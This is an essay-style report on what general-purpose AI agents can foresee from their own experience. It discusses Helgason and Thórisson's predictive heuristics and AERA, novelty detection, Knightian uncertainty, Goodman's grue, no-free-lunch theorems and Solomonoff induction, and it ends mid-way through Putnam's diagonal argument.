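# Limits of anticipation: what an agent can foresee from its own experience, and how it can prepare for the rest

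## What is the claim, and what do its terms mean?

Anticipation is acting on an expected event before it happens. A driver who brakes because a ball has rolled into the road is anticipating that a child will follow it. How far ahead an agent can anticipate depends on the information it has. People who want to build machines that learn for themselves have to decide what to expect of those machines when they encounter something new.

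In *Predictive Heuristics for Decision-Making in Real-World Environments*, Helgason, Thórisson and colleagues (2013) conceded that a general-purpose agent cannot "anticipate, prepare for or actively avoid" events that its experience gives it no basis to predict. They added that no known intelligence can either.

Helgi Páll Helgason, Kristinn R. Thórisson, Eric Nivel and Pei Wang presented the paper in Beijing at the sixth conference on artificial general intelligence. The field aims to build machines that can learn many tasks instead of one. The four asked how such a machine should choose its actions in the real world if nobody has told it beforehand what that world is like. They proposed that it should predict likely events from its own operational experience and so stay ahead of its environment. The concession marks the limit of this method. The remark about other intelligences matters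 too, because the limit is a defect of the design only if some people or animals escape it, which would mean they have something the design lacks.

### The agent and its experience

A general-purpose agent is a system meant to learn tasks and environments that its designers did not specify in advance. Domain knowledge consists of facts or rules about a particular environment that designers put into an agent before it runs. Such knowledge can be enough for a chess program, but probably not for a robot in a stranger's kitchen. Olson explains that robot designers often cannot foresee all the problems their robots will meet, so they cannot supply a complete understanding of them. Olson contrasts such open surroundings with "small worlds", which an agent's knowledge can cover almost completely. He also cites later work by Thórisson and others arguing that systems for open worlds should organize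 or program themselves instead of being finely tuned by engineers, and the 2013 paper is consistent with that view.

Operational experience is what an agent has itself observed and done since it started running. Inherited experience is information it did not gather itself, such as evolved instincts, testimony, designers' assumptions or training data. Domain knowledge is therefore one form of inherited experience.

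Most real systems combine inherited knowledge with operational experience. In *Anticipatory Artificial Intelligence*, Rovatsos describes how designers built AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. They built in the valid moves and the fact that Go involves no chance, then trained the program on 30 million positions from games between human experts. It then improved by playing millions of games against itself. The rules and the human positions are inherited. The self-play looks like operational experience, but it also counts as training data if the program's working life began with its first tournament match. Rovatsos points out that the designers were anticipating too, because they assumed that the expert games were representative and that self-play would cover most situations likely to arise. If they had been wrong, the program's foresight would have been worse.

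### Narrow and wide readings of "experience"

The 2013 claim changes with the scope of the word "experience".

On a narrow reading, the claim is that no known intelligence can anticipate an event unless its operational experience, meaning what it has itself seen and done, gives it grounds to do so. This is a factual claim, and one good counterexample would refute it. Two possible counterexamples are a newborn animal that hides from a predator it has never met and a child who avoids a power line because a parent said to. The child did experience hearing the warning, but the information about what power lines do came from someone else. Evidence is needed to determine whether such cases are real counterexamples.

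In its broad sense, "experience" includes everything an agent has inherited as well as what it has lived through. The claim then becomes that nobody can predict an event without information from some source that gives them grounds to predict it, and it is hard to see how that could be false. If somebody seemed to do this and the prediction came true, a defender of the claim would either find grounds for it in genes, books or upbringing, or call it a lucky guess. *RAPid-Learn* (2022), a paper on agents that recover from surprises in open-ended environments, defines novelty in much the same way, as an encounter that the agent can derive neither with its cognitive abilities nor from its previous experiences, given its domain knowledge. The definition is useful, but it already implies that no agent can foresee novelty, so nobody could discover this by experiment.

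The wide reading is still not quite a tautology, because it leaves open what counts as a ground. The definition in *RAPid-Learn* mentions cognitive abilities as well as experience. This matters because one agent may infer much more than another from an identical record if it reasons better.

The meaning of "experience" may shift from one reading to another. The agent in the 2013 proposal predicts from its operational experience, which suggests the narrow sense. The remark that no known intelligence does better sounds plausible about people, but perhaps only because readers count schooling, language and a long evolutionary history as part of people's experience. If "experience" means one thing for the machine and another for the human, the comparison doesn't show that they share a limit.

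### Anticipating, preparing and avoiding

The quoted phrase also conflates three abilities. One is anticipating an event, which means representing that specific event as likely before it happens and acting on that. The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), thought this ability separates animals from plants. A plant changes only as its surroundings change, while an animal can "see things coming", and since adjustment takes time, an animal that sees further ahead can adapt better.

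Preparation is any change made beforehand that reduces the harm of an event. Avoidance is acting so that an event does not happen. Neither requires anyone to have predicted the specific event.

A household with a fire extinguisher in the kitchen has prepared for a fire without predicting one, since its members think a fire this year is very unlikely. If they also make a habit of blowing out candles before bed, they may avoid a fire that none of them foresaw, and they will never find out that they did. A neighbor who smells smoke but owns no extinguisher anticipates a fire without being prepared for it.

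Knight, writing about business, also made this distinction. Better prediction is only one of the six ways he lists of dealing with uncertainty. Firms and people can also pool many cases so that the results even out, hand the uncertainty to those best placed to bear it, gain control over the future, spread losses, or choose activities that involve less uncertainty. On spreading losses, he remarks that it is better for a hundred people to lose a thousand dollars each than for one person to lose a hundred thousand, which holds whatever caused the loss.

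Whether a limit on anticipation carries over to the other two abilities depends on what "prepare for" means. If it means getting ready for a particular event because one expects it, the limit trivially carries over. Helgason and colleagues may have meant something like this, since they put "actively" in front of "avoid". If having the extinguisher counts as preparation, the limit doesn't carry over, and the claim that agents cannot prepare needs separate support.

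Marron, Pollack and colleagues (2020) argue in *Expecting the Unexpected* that designers can prepare autonomous systems for events they did not foresee. They say such events will always occur because people keep inventing things, the same system ends up in very different places and uses, and several overlooked events may happen at once. They offer design principles that, applied in advance, are meant to let a system cope. Their first page shows motorists in Japan in 2011 making U-turns in front of a tsunami wave. The drivers could do this because their cars were already able to turn around, whether or not they expected a tsunami that day.

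### Known and unknown kinds of event

The household faces a fairly easy problem because its members can all picture a fire, even though they don't know when or whether one will come. A fire is an event of a known kind for them, meaning that their model of the world can represent it. An event of an unknown kind is one that the agent's model cannot represent until it happens.

A toy example from Rovatsos shows what "no way to represent" means. He models a hotel safe with three states (locked, unlocked, alarm ringing) and two inputs (correct code, incorrect code), which makes six possible combinations of state and input. The model leaves out many things, including whether there is any money in the safe. If a thief unscrewed the safe from the wall and carried it off, nothing in the model would change. A longer record wouldn't help, because even a million more entries of correct and incorrect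 codes would contain no variable for where the safe is.

The formal part of the definition in *RAPid-Learn* describes the same situation for an agent that plans. Here, a novelty introduces entities E′, none of which are among the entities E the agent knows (E′ ∩ E = ∅). It also introduces states and operators (the planner's actions) that don't overlap with the known ones, and new predicates (properties or relations unknown to the agent). The agent can still find a plan, but the plan fails when carried out because the knowledge behind it was incomplete.

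Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016), in *Unknowns, Black Swans and Keynesian Uncertainty*, imagine a roulette player who knows only the European wheel, with pockets 0 to 36, and sits down at an American one, which has an extra pocket marked 00. This player has never thought of 00, although it is a possible outcome. The paper distinguishes this player from one who has heard of 00 but gives it a probability of zero, wrongly believing the wheel to be European. Both would be surprised if the ball landed on 00, but only the first lacks the concept. The first European sightings of black swans are an example of the second case, since Europeans had the idea of a black swan and thought it impossible.

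Whether an event is of a known kind depends on how finely one describes it. "The ball lands in some pocket" covers 00. Faulkner and colleagues note that if the question is only whether a war will break out, there are two possible answers, and nobody can have failed to imagine either. Knight had already noticed that it is "always possible to form classes if the bars are let down". Any event is of a known kind if it is described loosely enough, for example as "something goes badly wrong". But such a description tells an agent very little about what to do, although it might be enough for deciding to keep some savings.

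### Risk, uncertainty and "unknown unknowns"

Knight's book is the usual reference for distinctions of this sort, though his may not be the same one. He used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. Knight says that under risk one knows how outcomes are distributed in a group of cases, either by calculation or from past statistics, while under uncertainty one generally cannot form such a group because the situation is too close to unique.

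Knight's examples of risk are all events of a known kind whose individual instances are unpredictable. In one, borrowed from the economist von Mangoldt, a champagne maker cannot tell which bottles will burst, but a practically constant proportion of them do, so the maker treats the loss as a fixed cost. Insurance likewise turns the possible loss of a building to fire into a fixed cost. Knight contrasts these with a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory, who must rely on judgment because there are too few similar cases to tabulate.

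Readers have long disagreed about what is missing in the manufacturer's case. The common interpretation is that the probabilities are missing. Langlois and Cosgel (1993), in *Frank Knight on Risk, Uncertainty, and the Firm*, argue that the categories are missing. In their view, a house fire is a risk because the owner and insurer share the category "house burns down". Under uncertainty, a person must work out what could happen before attaching odds to it. They can cite Knight's statement that in such situations there is "no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances". If they are right, Knightian uncertainty is very close to uncertainty about events of an unknown kind.

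I think they go somewhat too far in that direction.

Knight's manufacturer can picture both a profitable extension and an unprofitable one. His main problem is a lack of comparable cases. For completeness, Knight separately lists occurrences "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgment. Faulkner and colleagues likewise place him among writers concerned mostly with possibilities that people have already imagined. Risk, then, always involves known kinds of event. Uncertainty includes known kinds for which nobody has usable statistics, such as the prospect of a European war, John Maynard Keynes's 1937 example. It also includes unknown kinds, but only as its extreme case.

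The phrase "unknown unknowns" comes closer. Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, made it famous at a news briefing in February 2002, but engineers had used it for decades. Faulkner and colleagues define an unknown unknown as a gap in knowledge that a person is unaware of having. By that definition, the pocket 00 is a slightly different case. The player knows that he doesn't know where the ball will stop, but has failed to imagine one of the possible answers. He could discover it by asking the croupier which numbers are on the wheel. A guest who has no idea that the casino has a back room wouldn't think to ask what goes on in it. Either gap can produce an event of an unknown kind.

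Whether an event is of an unknown kind depends on the agent. The croupier, for example, has known about 00 all along. Someone better informed can make an unknown kind known to an agent by describing it, which is another reason it matters whether testimony counts as experience.

The claim raises several questions. How does an agent that starts without domain knowledge make predictions from its own record, and which events could it never learn to predict this way? Can it estimate from what it has seen how much it has not seen? Does any animal or person refute the narrow reading of the claim, and how far can a theory or a trained model predict beyond the observations it is based on? The extinguisher only helps with fires, which leaves a harder question. Can an agent prepare at all for an event it cannot even represent, and how much would that help if it never recovers from the first surprise?

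## How does an agent without domain knowledge look ahead?

A driver is doing 50 km/h when a child steps into the road 20 meters ahead. If the driver needs one second to react and the brakes then slow the car by 7 meters per second every second, the car travels about 14 meters before braking begins and needs another 14 to stop, so it reaches the child at roughly 37 km/h. With the same brakes and reflexes, the car would have stopped about 6 meters short of the child if the driver had begun to react one second sooner, on seeing a ball roll out ahead of the child.

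The same arithmetic applies to any controller, a device or program that steers something toward a goal. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) lists what a machine needs to keep working outside the laboratory without its designers. Requirement R5 is that it anticipate its environment, because a controller that can only react will "lag behind its target".

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics (the study of control in machines and animals), described two kinds of regulator in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). One responds to the cause of a disturbance before it has had its effect, and the other responds to the error, the gap that has opened between how things are and how they should be. An ordinary thermostat responds to errors, turning on the heating only after the room gets slightly too cold. A heating system with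 an outdoor sensor responds to a cause and can turn the heat up before the room cools. Ashby noted that a regulator working from errors can never be perfect, because if it prevented every error it would have nothing to respond to.

A big advantage of error control is that nobody has to list the causes of error beforehand. The thermostat corrects for an open window or a crowd of warm guests without representing either. But this works only if errors start small and the regulator can correct them, which isn't true for the driver, because the first error is the collision.

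An agent can respond to causes only if it knows what they lead to. Designers can build knowledge of the effect of cold weather into a heating system, but a general-purpose agent has to find most links between cause and effect for itself.

### Working with too little knowledge and too little time

Nivel, Thórisson and their co-workers built an architecture for this purpose called AERA (Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture). An AERA system starts from a "seed", a small amount of code that its designers write, and learns the rest as it runs. Nivel and colleagues accept that no system can build itself from scratch, but little of the seed concerns any particular environment.

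They also adopt what Pei Wang, who co-wrote the 2013 prediction paper, calls the assumption of insufficient knowledge and resources. The agent never knows enough about its surroundings and never has enough time, memory or computing power to work everything out. Wang defines intelligence as adapting under these conditions, so nobody should expect the agent to behave optimally, only to do its best with what it has.

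A further assumption is that the world's laws stay stable long enough for the agent to see the same states, and the same changes between states, more than once. Without this regularity, the agent couldn't use its past experience to predict what comes next. Nivel and colleagues still expect the world to contain processes that are random for all practical purposes, and to enter states that neither the agent nor its designers have met before.

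According to R5, an agent has to keep predicting while it plans, since a plan based on old predictions may already be wrong. It doesn't have the resources to predict every possible change, so it should predict only those that bear on its goals. An agent can therefore miss an event it had enough experience to predict, because none of its goals gave it a reason to compute that prediction. The 2013 concession covers only the limit that comes from experience, but limited computation can also restrict what an agent foresees.

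### Why not consider everything?

A simple chess program looks ahead by listing every legal move, scoring each resulting position, and choosing the best move. It can repeat this for several moves. This method fails outside games, as Helgason (2013) explains in *General Attention Mechanism for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, the doctoral thesis that sets out the prediction proposal at greater length. Positions and speeds vary continuously. Even rounded to 32 bits, each such quantity can take more than four billion values, so a situation with three of them has about 8 × 10²⁸ possible states. Real events also don't happen in turns, and actions sometimes fail.

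The agent also has too many internal options to consider them all. Helgason imagines a system with 10,000 small programs and 25,000 pieces of data. If each program needs one piece of data and can use any piece, the system could run 250 million different computations next. Just listing them would take time it needs for acting.

One standard alternative is a Markov decision process, which models each action as leading to various next states with set probabilities and so allows for actions that fail. Helgason rejects it because tracking all the possible consequences takes even more computation, and because fixed probabilities over a fixed set of states cannot represent a truly novel situation.

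The objection about novelty is correct but less serious than it looks. Many learning methods estimate the probabilities as they go instead of fixing them in advance. Helgason's own method also cannot account for a novel situation until after it has happened, though it lets the agent add new predictors at any time and revise its trust in the old ones.

### From suggested actions to a choice

The method is called predictive heuristics. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that lets a search avoid examining every possibility, and it usually comes from people who know the problem. Here the agent uses its own predictions instead to decide which futures to examine.

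Helgason illustrates the method with an imaginary self-driving car that has trained in a simulator. Each of its goals describes part of a desired state and has a priority. Arriving on time has priority 0.2, staying on the road 0.4, avoiding collisions 0.6, and avoiding collisions with pedestrians 1.0. In the example, a child on the sidewalk starts to cross in front of the car.

The system first suggests a few actions that might serve the threatened goal, based on its record of what has helped with similar goals. The candidates are braking, sounding the horn, swerving into the other lane and swerving onto the sidewalk. The system always includes inaction too, so that it can compare acting with doing nothing.

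The agent then uses predictors, each of which takes part of the present situation and a proposed action, and outputs a future state. It builds them from its operational history by looking for changes that seem to have caused other changes. The predictors produce a small set of future states, which need not all be one step ahead, as positions in chess are. For example, the agent can weigh a possible collision in two seconds against a possible late arrival in twenty minutes.

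Next, it evaluates each state. Every goal has an urgency, which depends on how far the predicted state is from the goal's deadline, compared with the other intervals under consideration. Urgency and priority together give the utility of achieving the goal at that moment. The expected value of a predicted state S′ is then

EV(S′) = Likelihood(S′) × Σ A(g, S′) · U(g, S′)

where the sum runs over all active goals g, U is the utility of the goal, and A is +1 if the state achieves the goal and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose that protecting the child has utility 1 and punctuality has utility 0.2. A state in which the child is safe and the car is late adds up to 0.8. If its likelihood is 0.86, its expected value is about 0.69. A state in which the car is on time and hits the child comes to −0.69 at the same likelihood.

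Finally, the system picks the action that leads to the best state. In Helgason's example, a car is coming in the other lane and people are on the sidewalk, so swerving either way scores badly. Braking scores 0.7, despite the risk of a collision with the car behind. Sounding the horn has perhaps a 30 percent chance of stopping the child and doesn't interfere with braking, so the car brakes and sounds the horn. These numbers are illustrative, since Helgason worked through the case only on paper.

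### How much to trust a prediction

The likelihood in the formula comes from NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, which Wang designed to reason with insufficient knowledge and resources. NARS measures how well evidence supports a statement. Helgason treats a prediction as a kind of statement, and so can use the same measure. If a predictor has made w predictions and w⁺ of them came true, then

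frequency f = w⁺/w

confidence c = w/(w + k)

expectation e = c(f − 1/2) + 1/2

Frequency is the success rate. Confidence measures how much evidence that rate is based on. It approaches 1 as the record grows but never reaches it, because in a changing world no number of successes guarantees the next one. The constant k sets how much evidence the agent needs before it trusts a record, and Helgason fixes it at 1. Expectation is the success rate adjusted toward one half when evidence is limited.

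Take a predictor that has been right 9 times out of 10. Its frequency is 0.9 and its confidence is 10/11, or about 0.91. Its expectation is therefore 0.91 × 0.4 + 0.5, or about 0.86. Some other records look like this:

| Predictor's record | Frequency | Confidence | Expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 right out of 100 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 9 right out of 10 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| 1 right out of 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
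| No predictions yet | 0.50 (by convention) | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 right out of 10 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.14 |
| No predictor for the event | none | none | none |

The expectation simplifies to (w⁺ + k/2)/(w + k), so the agent behaves as if it had already seen k extra cases, half of them successes. With k = 2, this is Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century formula for the chance that something will happen again.

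The choice of k matters when records are short. With k = 1, a predictor that has been right once scores 0.75 and outranks one that has been right 7 times out of 10, which scores 0.68. With k = 10, the order reverses, and they score about 0.55 and 0.60. An agent with a small k learns fast but is easily fooled by coincidence.

Chains of predictions cause another difficulty, because the agent looks several steps ahead by multiplying the likelihoods of the steps. Five steps at 0.86 come to about 0.47, which is lower than the 0.50 that a single untested predictor gets. So an untested guess can outrank a sequence of well-supported inferences. Helgason warns that the likelihood only ranks predictions and is not a true probability. But multiplying along a chain makes sense mainly for probabilities, so the warning doesn't remove the problem.

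### The event that gets no score

Suppose the road is about to collapse under the car, and nothing like this has happened before, in the simulator or outside it. The system gives the collapse no likelihood rating, not even a very low one, because it can rate only predicted states, and no predictor outputs a state in which the road is gone.

This is worse than a low rating, because the system still examines an event with a likelihood of 0.14 and can change what it does if the event is bad enough. According to Helgason, when the system predicts an undesirable event, it can create an explicit goal of avoiding it, which then attracts computation and suggestions for action. The system never predicts the collapse, so it creates no such goal, and the car drives on as if the road were certain to hold.

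This also helps explain the wording of the 2013 concession that the agent can't actively avoid what it can't predict. In this design, to "actively avoid" something appears to mean forming a goal to avoid it, and that goal depends on a prediction. If so, the concession follows from how the system works. The car might still escape the collapse by luck, or because a rule about speed happened to keep it short of the weak spot.

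The thesis repeats the concession almost word for word and explains it. It argues that the system should spend its resources on probable events because improbable ones are far more numerous, and that it will therefore miss events its experience cannot predict. Helgason adds no argument there for the remark that no known intelligence does better.

Saving computation explains only some of the system's failures to foresee events. A system may skip a future that its predictors could have generated because it seemed too unlikely to be worth computing, and a faster computer would help with that. But if no predictor can output the event, a faster computer will only generate more of the wrong futures. Rovatsos's model of the hotel safe had this second problem, because it had no variable for the safe's location. The mathematical proofs that no predictor succeeds in every environment apply to any design,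 not only the one described here.

An agent can also anticipate some unprecedented events, because its predictors can generalize. The car has never seen this particular child, so the system gives the child a new label, but its predictors for pedestrians in general still apply. Whether the agent can anticipate an event depends on whether some predictor covers it under a useful description.

### What AERA does

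AERA is an implemented system that contains much of this machinery. Its knowledge consists of small executable models of the form A → B. If the system observes A, the model predicts B. If B is a goal, the system runs the same model backward to derive A as a subgoal. For example, one model predicts where a box will be after a command to move it. Given a target position for the box, the same model produces the command. Each model has a success rate, and models that predict well get more chances to run. Before committing to a goal, the system simulates several ways of reaching it, up to a fixed time horizon.

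When a prediction fails and none of its existing models predicted the failure, AERA builds new models from the data it gathered while waiting for the outcome. It can therefore expect an event of that sort only after one has already happened.

According to Helgason, AERA also discards incoming data that match no pattern derived from a current goal or prediction, so it can draw on only part of what its sensors have received. For example, a faint tremor in the road on an earlier trip could have been the basis for a predictor, but if the tremor was unrelated to the system's goals at the time, the system kept no record of it.

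Nivel and colleagues report that a prototype learned to hold real-time dialogue with people by watching others do it. This is good evidence that a system can build working predictors from a small seed and its own observations. It is a weak test of first encounters, because people in conversation supply examples of the behavior the system has to learn. OpenAERA's *Publications*, the project's selection of key papers, includes work up to 2023. Topics that year included causal reasoning under uncertainty and systems that explain their own actions.

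### Noticing what nobody predicted

The group also looked for ways to reduce the effect of this limit, such as making the agent notice surprises quickly. Psychologists distinguish top-down attention, which follows a person's goals, from bottom-up attention, which responds to unusual stimuli. For example, someone absorbed in a conversation at a party may still hear their own name from across the room.

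Helgason proposed a bottom-up mechanism that scores incoming data for novelty. It sorts each observation into categories and checks how common those categories have been. In one example, a report of a table's position scores 40 percent, while a report of a cup's position scores 100 percent because the system has recorded other properties of the cup but never its position. A second score measures how far a value lies from its usual range, and the average of the two scores determines how much the observation's priority rises. Repeated observations gradually stop being novel, much as people stop noticing the sound of a fan.

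Helgason's best illustration is an unmanned aircraft targeted by a missile. The aircraft has no predictor for the launch. But a new moving object scores high on novelty, so the system processes it ahead of fuel consumption and arrival times. It may recognize the object as a threat, or extrapolate its path and find that the path ends at the aircraft. Evasion then becomes its most important goal.

Here the system anticipates the impact but not the launch. That can be enough if the time between the first sign and the harm is longer than the system's response time, as with the ball and the child. The system also needs a predictor that applies to the new object, in this case a general one about motion. If the first sign is the harm itself, novelty detection only helps afterward.

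Helgason stated that nobody had yet implemented this mechanism. AERA has a narrower version, which detects mismatches between its predictions and its observations. Because AERA predicts only what matters to its current goals, it may overlook an odd event that would matter to a later goal. A later part of this report covers tests of other novelty detectors.

### How alert should an agent be?

Watching for novelty uses resources that the current task could have used. The thesis gives the system two settings that control how much. The deliberation ratio is the share of all resources that go into deciding what to do, and the focused/alert ratio is the part of that share reserved for current goals. With a deliberation ratio of 0.3 and a focused/alert ratio of 0.8, the system uses 6 percent of its resources to watch for the unexpected.

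In an earlier design proposal, *On Attention Mechanisms for AGI Architectures*, Helgason, Nivel and Thórisson (2012) write that a system misses important events if it is too focused and struggles to finish anything if it is too alert. They conclude that the right balance depends on the environment, so designers can't set it in advance and the system has to learn it from experience.

But then the setting can fail in the same way as the predictions. After a long quiet spell, a system will learn that alertness is wasteful, and nothing in its experience will correct this before the first bad surprise. The thesis also recommends reducing alertness when a deadline is close, which is reasonable for most deadlines but leaves the system least watchful when it is in a hurry. A designer could guard against both problems by setting a minimum level of alertness, and Helgason says that some resources must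 always go to it. Such a minimum is inherited knowledge, since the agent did not learn it.

### Exploring before the surprise comes

An agent can also seek experience before it needs it. *Resource-Bounded Machines are Motivated to be Effective, Efficient, and Curious*, a paper by Steunebrink, Koutník and colleagues from the same 2013 conference, describes curiosity as a way to "fill in gaps" in an agent's knowledge, so that the agent is better prepared for unexpected events and tasks.

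Curiosity in this technical sense means that the agent gets an internal reward when it becomes better at compressing its observations, which is describing them more briefly by finding patterns in them. Novelty alone is not enough for a reward. A screen of random static is always new, but the agent gets no reward from watching it because it has no pattern to learn. The agent also soon stops getting a reward in a dark room, because it has already found the only pattern there.

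Steunebrink and colleagues argue that an agent can prepare for the unknown, though they acknowledge that this may seem impossible. They reason that because the world is regular, patterns an agent finds today have some chance of being useful in tasks it hasn't met yet. A robot that has pushed many objects around for no particular reason will have a better idea of what happens when an unfamiliar one starts to slide. This is preparation more than prediction, since the robot doesn't need to know which object will slide or when. The argument is sensible, but it doesn't help with events that follow none of the patterns the robot has found.

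The proposed machine would alternate between work, supervised play, and "dreaming", in which it is disconnected from the world and processes stored events. Play is supervised because exploring can be dangerous.

For AERA, they suggest looking for models whose confidence is changing quickly and testing them by creating their starting conditions. If a model predicts that A leads to B, the system makes A happen and watches for B. This would improve uncertain models, and the system might also find something new by chance. But it directs exploration toward questions the system can already formulate, which don't include events of an unknown kind. This was also only a proposal, and they state that AERA still lacked an exploration heuristic, though it had the parts needed to build one.

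### Adapting at once

*The Holon System* (Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel, 2022) focuses on what happens after conditions change. It proposes defining general intelligence by the ability to do "Work on Command". In its example, a factory system is assembling product X when someone tells it to stop immediately and make product Y, with most of its old tools, a few new ones, and a list of defects to avoid. To do this, the system must accept a change of task or environment at any time, reuse what it already knows, and replan without stopping to retrain.

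They contrast this with a neural network whose weights stay fixed after training. The contrast was overstated even then, and is more so now. A language model with fixed weights can follow new instructions and learn from examples as soon as they appear in its input. But none of this changes its weights, so it needs some external memory to carry what it learned into the next task.

The paper presents Holon as an implemented system that meets the paper's definition, but it contains no test results. When a prediction fails, Holon is supposed to use the difference between what it predicted and what happened to repair its model of the world, and it can add new dimensions to that model. If this works as described, an unknown kind of event becomes a known one soon after it first occurs.

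In Ashby's terms, this is a very fast regulator that responds to errors. Speed may be enough for a factory that has to switch products. A driver who reacted instantly would stop in about 14 meters, which would save the child 20 meters ahead but not a child who stepped out 10 meters ahead.

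## Which events are beyond any predictor?

Better brakes would help the driver, and a faster computer would let Helgason's system examine more futures. Other limits remain however fast the agent is. Any record of the past fits more than one future, which limits what an agent can learn from it, and differences in the world too small to measure can grow until they determine what happens.

### From a record to a prediction

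The Scottish philosopher David Hume set out the basic difficulty in 1739. Someone who has eaten bread a thousand times expects the next loaf to be nourishing too. This assumes that the future will resemble the past. Logic cannot prove that assumption, since there is no contradiction in bread becoming poisonous tomorrow. People have found many times that the future turned out like the past, but using this to justify the assumption is circular, because it is evidence about tomorrow only if they already assume that tomorrow will be like the past.

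Nivel and colleagues made an assumption of this kind, that the world's laws stay stable. Hume's argument means that an agent cannot derive this assumption from its operational experience, so its designers have to build it in. The argument gives no reason to think the assumption false.

In 1955 the American philosopher Nelson Goodman added a second difficulty. An object is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before 2100, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so both patterns fit all the observations. But a person who extends the green pattern expects the emeralds that miners dig up in 2100 to be green, while a person who extends the grue pattern expects them to be blue.

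Goodman rejected the objection that grue is an artificial concept because its definition mentions a date. He answered that whether a definition needs a date depends on the language one starts with. Someone who grew up with "grue" and the matching word "bleen" (blue before 2100, green after) would have to mention a date to define "green". So an agent that assumes the future will resemble the past still needs a prior preference about which resemblances count.

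Both puzzles involve known kinds of events. Anyone can imagine a poisonous loaf or a blue emerald, but the record alone gives no reason to expect a nourishing loaf rather than a poisonous one, or a green emerald rather than a blue one.

### What if all possible worlds counted equally?

Suppose a robot has to cross a floor of ten tiles, each of which will either hold its weight or collapse. It has tested the first three, and all of them held. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible floors, and the tests rule out all but 128. The fourth tile holds in 64 of those and collapses in the other 64. If every possible floor is equally likely, the robot has learned nothing about the fourth tile. The same would be true if the first three had collapsed.

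This is a small case of a "no free lunch" theorem, which the mathematician and physicist David Wolpert proved in 1996. Under the theorem, every learner gets exactly 50 percent of unseen cases right, averaged over all possible yes-or-no classification problems (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023, *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*). On this average, a sophisticated method does no better than a coin toss or a method that always bets against the evidence.

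The result depends heavily on the averaging. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, object that giving every problem equal weight already implies that training data carry no evidence about unseen cases, so the assumption contains the conclusion. Equal weighting also amounts to a strong belief about what worlds are like, because nearly all possible worlds are patternless. Of all the ways to label a thousand tiles, fewer than one in 500 has a description even ten bits shorter than a plain list of the labels, because there are far fewer short descriptions than labelings.

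Builders lay a real floor from one batch of tiles over one set of joists, so tiles that have held are good evidence about their neighbors. Goldblum and colleagues argue that how much the theorem matters in practice depends on which problems the world contains and how well a learner's built-in preferences suit them.

This is a good answer for an engineer, though Hume would have pointed out that all the evidence for structure in the world comes from the past. The theorem still supports a more modest conclusion. Any preference that helps a learner in some worlds hurts it in others, so a learner can at best be good in the worlds it is likely to meet, not in all of them.

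### Solomonoff's attempt to include everything

If every learner needs preferences, perhaps a very broad set would be enough. In 1964 the American researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed a prediction method that covers every pattern a computer could produce. The agent's observations come as a string of 0s and 1s, which can encode data such as camera images or bank records. Each hypothesis is a program that generates such strings. Before seeing any data, the method gives a program of length L bits a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so a program ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. When a digit arrives, hypotheses that gave it a high probability gain weight and the others lose it. The method then predicts the next digit by taking the weighted average of the surviving hypotheses' predictions.

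Solomonoff proved in 1978 that this works remarkably well. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program for the process that really generates the data. At each step, take the difference between the method's probability for a 1 and the true probability, and square it. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, describes the theorem as the key result in favor of the method: the sum of these squared errors, over an infinite future, stays below a limit set by K. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) gives the limit as −½ ln P, where P is the method's starting weight for the true process. Putting 2⁻ᴷ for P turns this into

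total expected squared error ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K ≈ 0.35 K

For a process with K = 1,000, which is about as much information as 125 typed characters, the total is at most about 347. If the process involves no chance, a confident wrong prediction adds nearly 1 to the total, so the method can only ever make a few hundred of them. A fifty-fifty prediction adds 0.25, so the method can make at most 1,386 of those.

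The total is finite because the true process is in the mixture from the beginning, with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The mixture therefore assigns any record at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ times the probability that the true process assigns it. This puts a fixed limit on the total extra error from not knowing the true process, however long the method runs.

The bound limits how many errors the method makes, but not when it makes them. Suppose a bridge sends a 0 each time it carries a truck safely and a 1 each time it fails to. It sends a billion 0s and after that only 1s. The program that generates this sequence is short, because "a billion" takes few symbols to write. After some thousands of crossings, the method assigns a probability close to 1 to the next digit being 0, and it still does when the bridge collapses. This mistake is only one of the 347 that the bound allows, but an agent on the bridge may die in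 the collapse and never benefit from the method's later accuracy.

Since the total error is finite, errors must eventually become small, but this doesn't show when. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* later bounded the remaining error by roughly the amount of information about the true process that the record has not yet revealed. In the bridge example, a long run of 0s contains almost no information about the date of the collapse, so the bound still allows for most of the error from that surprise on the day it happens.

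The choice of programming language raises Goodman's puzzle again. The grue hypothesis needs a longer program than the green hypothesis if the language has "green" built in, and a shorter one if it has "grue" built in. Any general-purpose language can imitate any other with a translation program of fixed length, so the choice matters less and less in the long run. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, points out that this is weak reassurance, because for any particular record, two choices of language can lead to probabilities that differ by any factor, however large.

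### Putnam's diagonal argument

A worse defect of Solomonoff's method is that no computer can run it. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam proved in 1963 that for any method a computer can run, there is a computable pattern it never learns. He was criticizing Rudolf Carnap, who had hoped to turn inductive reasoning into a formal system.

For any predictor that a computer can run, the proof constructs a sequence of binary digits that the predictor always gets wrong. A program runs the predictor on the digits so far, starting with none, adds the digit it did not predict, and repeats this forever. The sequence is computable because a program generates it. If the predictor gives probabilities instead of firm guesses, the program adds a digit to which the predictor assigns a probability of 50 percent or less.

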